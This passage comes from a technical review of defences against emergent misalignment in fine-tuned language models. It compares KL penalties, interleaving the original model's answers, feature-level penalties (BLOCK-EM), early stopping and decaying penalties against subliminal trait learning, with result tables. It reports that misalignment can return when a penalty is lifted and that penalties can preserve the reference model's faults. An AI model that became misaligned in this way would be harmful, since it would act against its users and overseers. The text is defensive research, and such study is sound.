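At λ = 0.1, the penalty removed 91% of the general misbehaviour and 46% of the learning. At λ = 0.03, it removed almost none of the learning but left more than half of the misbehaviour. No tested value of λ produced a model that was both safe and well trained.

#### What harmless learning costs

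How much the penalty reduced learning on harmless tasks depended on the task. One test gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, for example by swapping plus and times. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved between 30% and 38% of these problems. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, it solved 0% or 1%, no better than before training. But on questions about Faroese texts, where the original model scored 0%, the fine-tuned model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

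Minimising the loss would not by itself cause total failure in the arithmetic test. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of one in a million, and the code averages both loss terms over the same tokens. At λ = 0.1, the loss is then lowest when the model gives that token a probability of about 0.7 with reverse KL or 0.9 with forward KL. An answer that needs several such tokens would often be wrong, but not always. The single pass over the data may have ended before the model reached these probabilities, and each score comes from a single run.

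Kaczér and colleagues also used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty of β = 0.1, but fell to 61.3% at β = 1.

#### Penalising other prompts

Another of their defences amounts to a penalty computed on different prompts. They had the original model answer general, harmless prompts and mixed the answers into the fine-tuning data, adding 5% to its size. This acts as a forward-KL penalty, as Li and colleagues' rehearsal on solved problems does. They call the method on-policy interleaving, although the answers come from the original model and not the one in training. A further variant used existing safety examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did.

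| Defence | General, 7B | Training domain, 7B | General, 32B | Training domain, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL on the fine-tuning data, λ = 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Original model's answers to general prompts | 1.9% | 36.6% | 5.1% | 42.9% |
| Selected safety examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

On the smaller model, keeping the model close to the original on general prompts was about as effective as doing so on the fine-tuning data, and it did not impair learning. This makes sense because the fine-tuning data are where a customer wants the model to change. The KL penalty kept the model more coherent, however. The 7B model gave incoherent answers to about 1% of general questions with the KL penalty, about 14% with the original model's answers in the data, and 18% with no defence.

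The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo and colleagues explain that a model can become generally harmful through smaller and more stable weight changes than it needs to become harmful in only one domain.

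#### Alternatives to an output penalty

A KL penalty resists every change in the output, harmful or not. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) instead penalises changes in a small set of internal features found to control misaligned behaviour. The penalty applies only when fine-tuning pushes one of these features past its original level in the harmful direction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six domains, it cut emergent misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the trained task by about 4%. The paper reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than with KL regularisation. Finding the features requires a misaligned copy of the model, and misalignment can return if training continues for long, apparently through other features.

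*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) proposes stopping fine-tuning earlier. Across its checkpoints, models learned the target task before they became misaligned, so an early checkpoint can have most of the skill without the misalignment. Where task learning and misalignment overlapped, stopping at 75% to 87% of task progress still gave an aligned model. Checkpoints are not available for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the original removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

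*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty whose coefficient decays during training to counter subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. The paper studies how the penalty's timing and strength affect the tradeoff between learning the task and suppressing the trait.

### Keeping the reference's faults

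Fine-tuning on harmless data also changes behaviour. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery and bias. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the results by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed them by 1.5. They say they used a KL penalty in the RLVR runs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of on-policy data from that of the penalty.

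They did vary the penalty in SFT, on two models. Raising its coefficient from 0 to 0.5 cut the average change from 4.7 to 2.3 points and the number of clearly changed results from 32 to 13 out of 112. They doubt that early stopping would do as well, because much of the change had already happened by the time the models learned the task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a different finding, perhaps because it studies emergent misalignment rather than the side effects of training on ordinary mathematics and programming data.

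About half of the changes under SFT were improvements, and a stronger penalty reversed those as well. The penalty measures only distance from the original model, so it discourages correcting a fault as well as losing a safeguard. Kaczér and colleagues assume that their reference model is aligned.

If the reward is the same with or without a fault, the optimal policy preserves the fault at any β, because responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference. When the reward is lower for responses with the fault, correcting an occasional fault takes little divergence. Reducing a habit from 10% of responses to 1% takes only 0.07 nats of reverse KL, while reducing one from 99% to 1% takes 4.5 nats. The penalty therefore most strongly preserves faults that the reference almost always shows.
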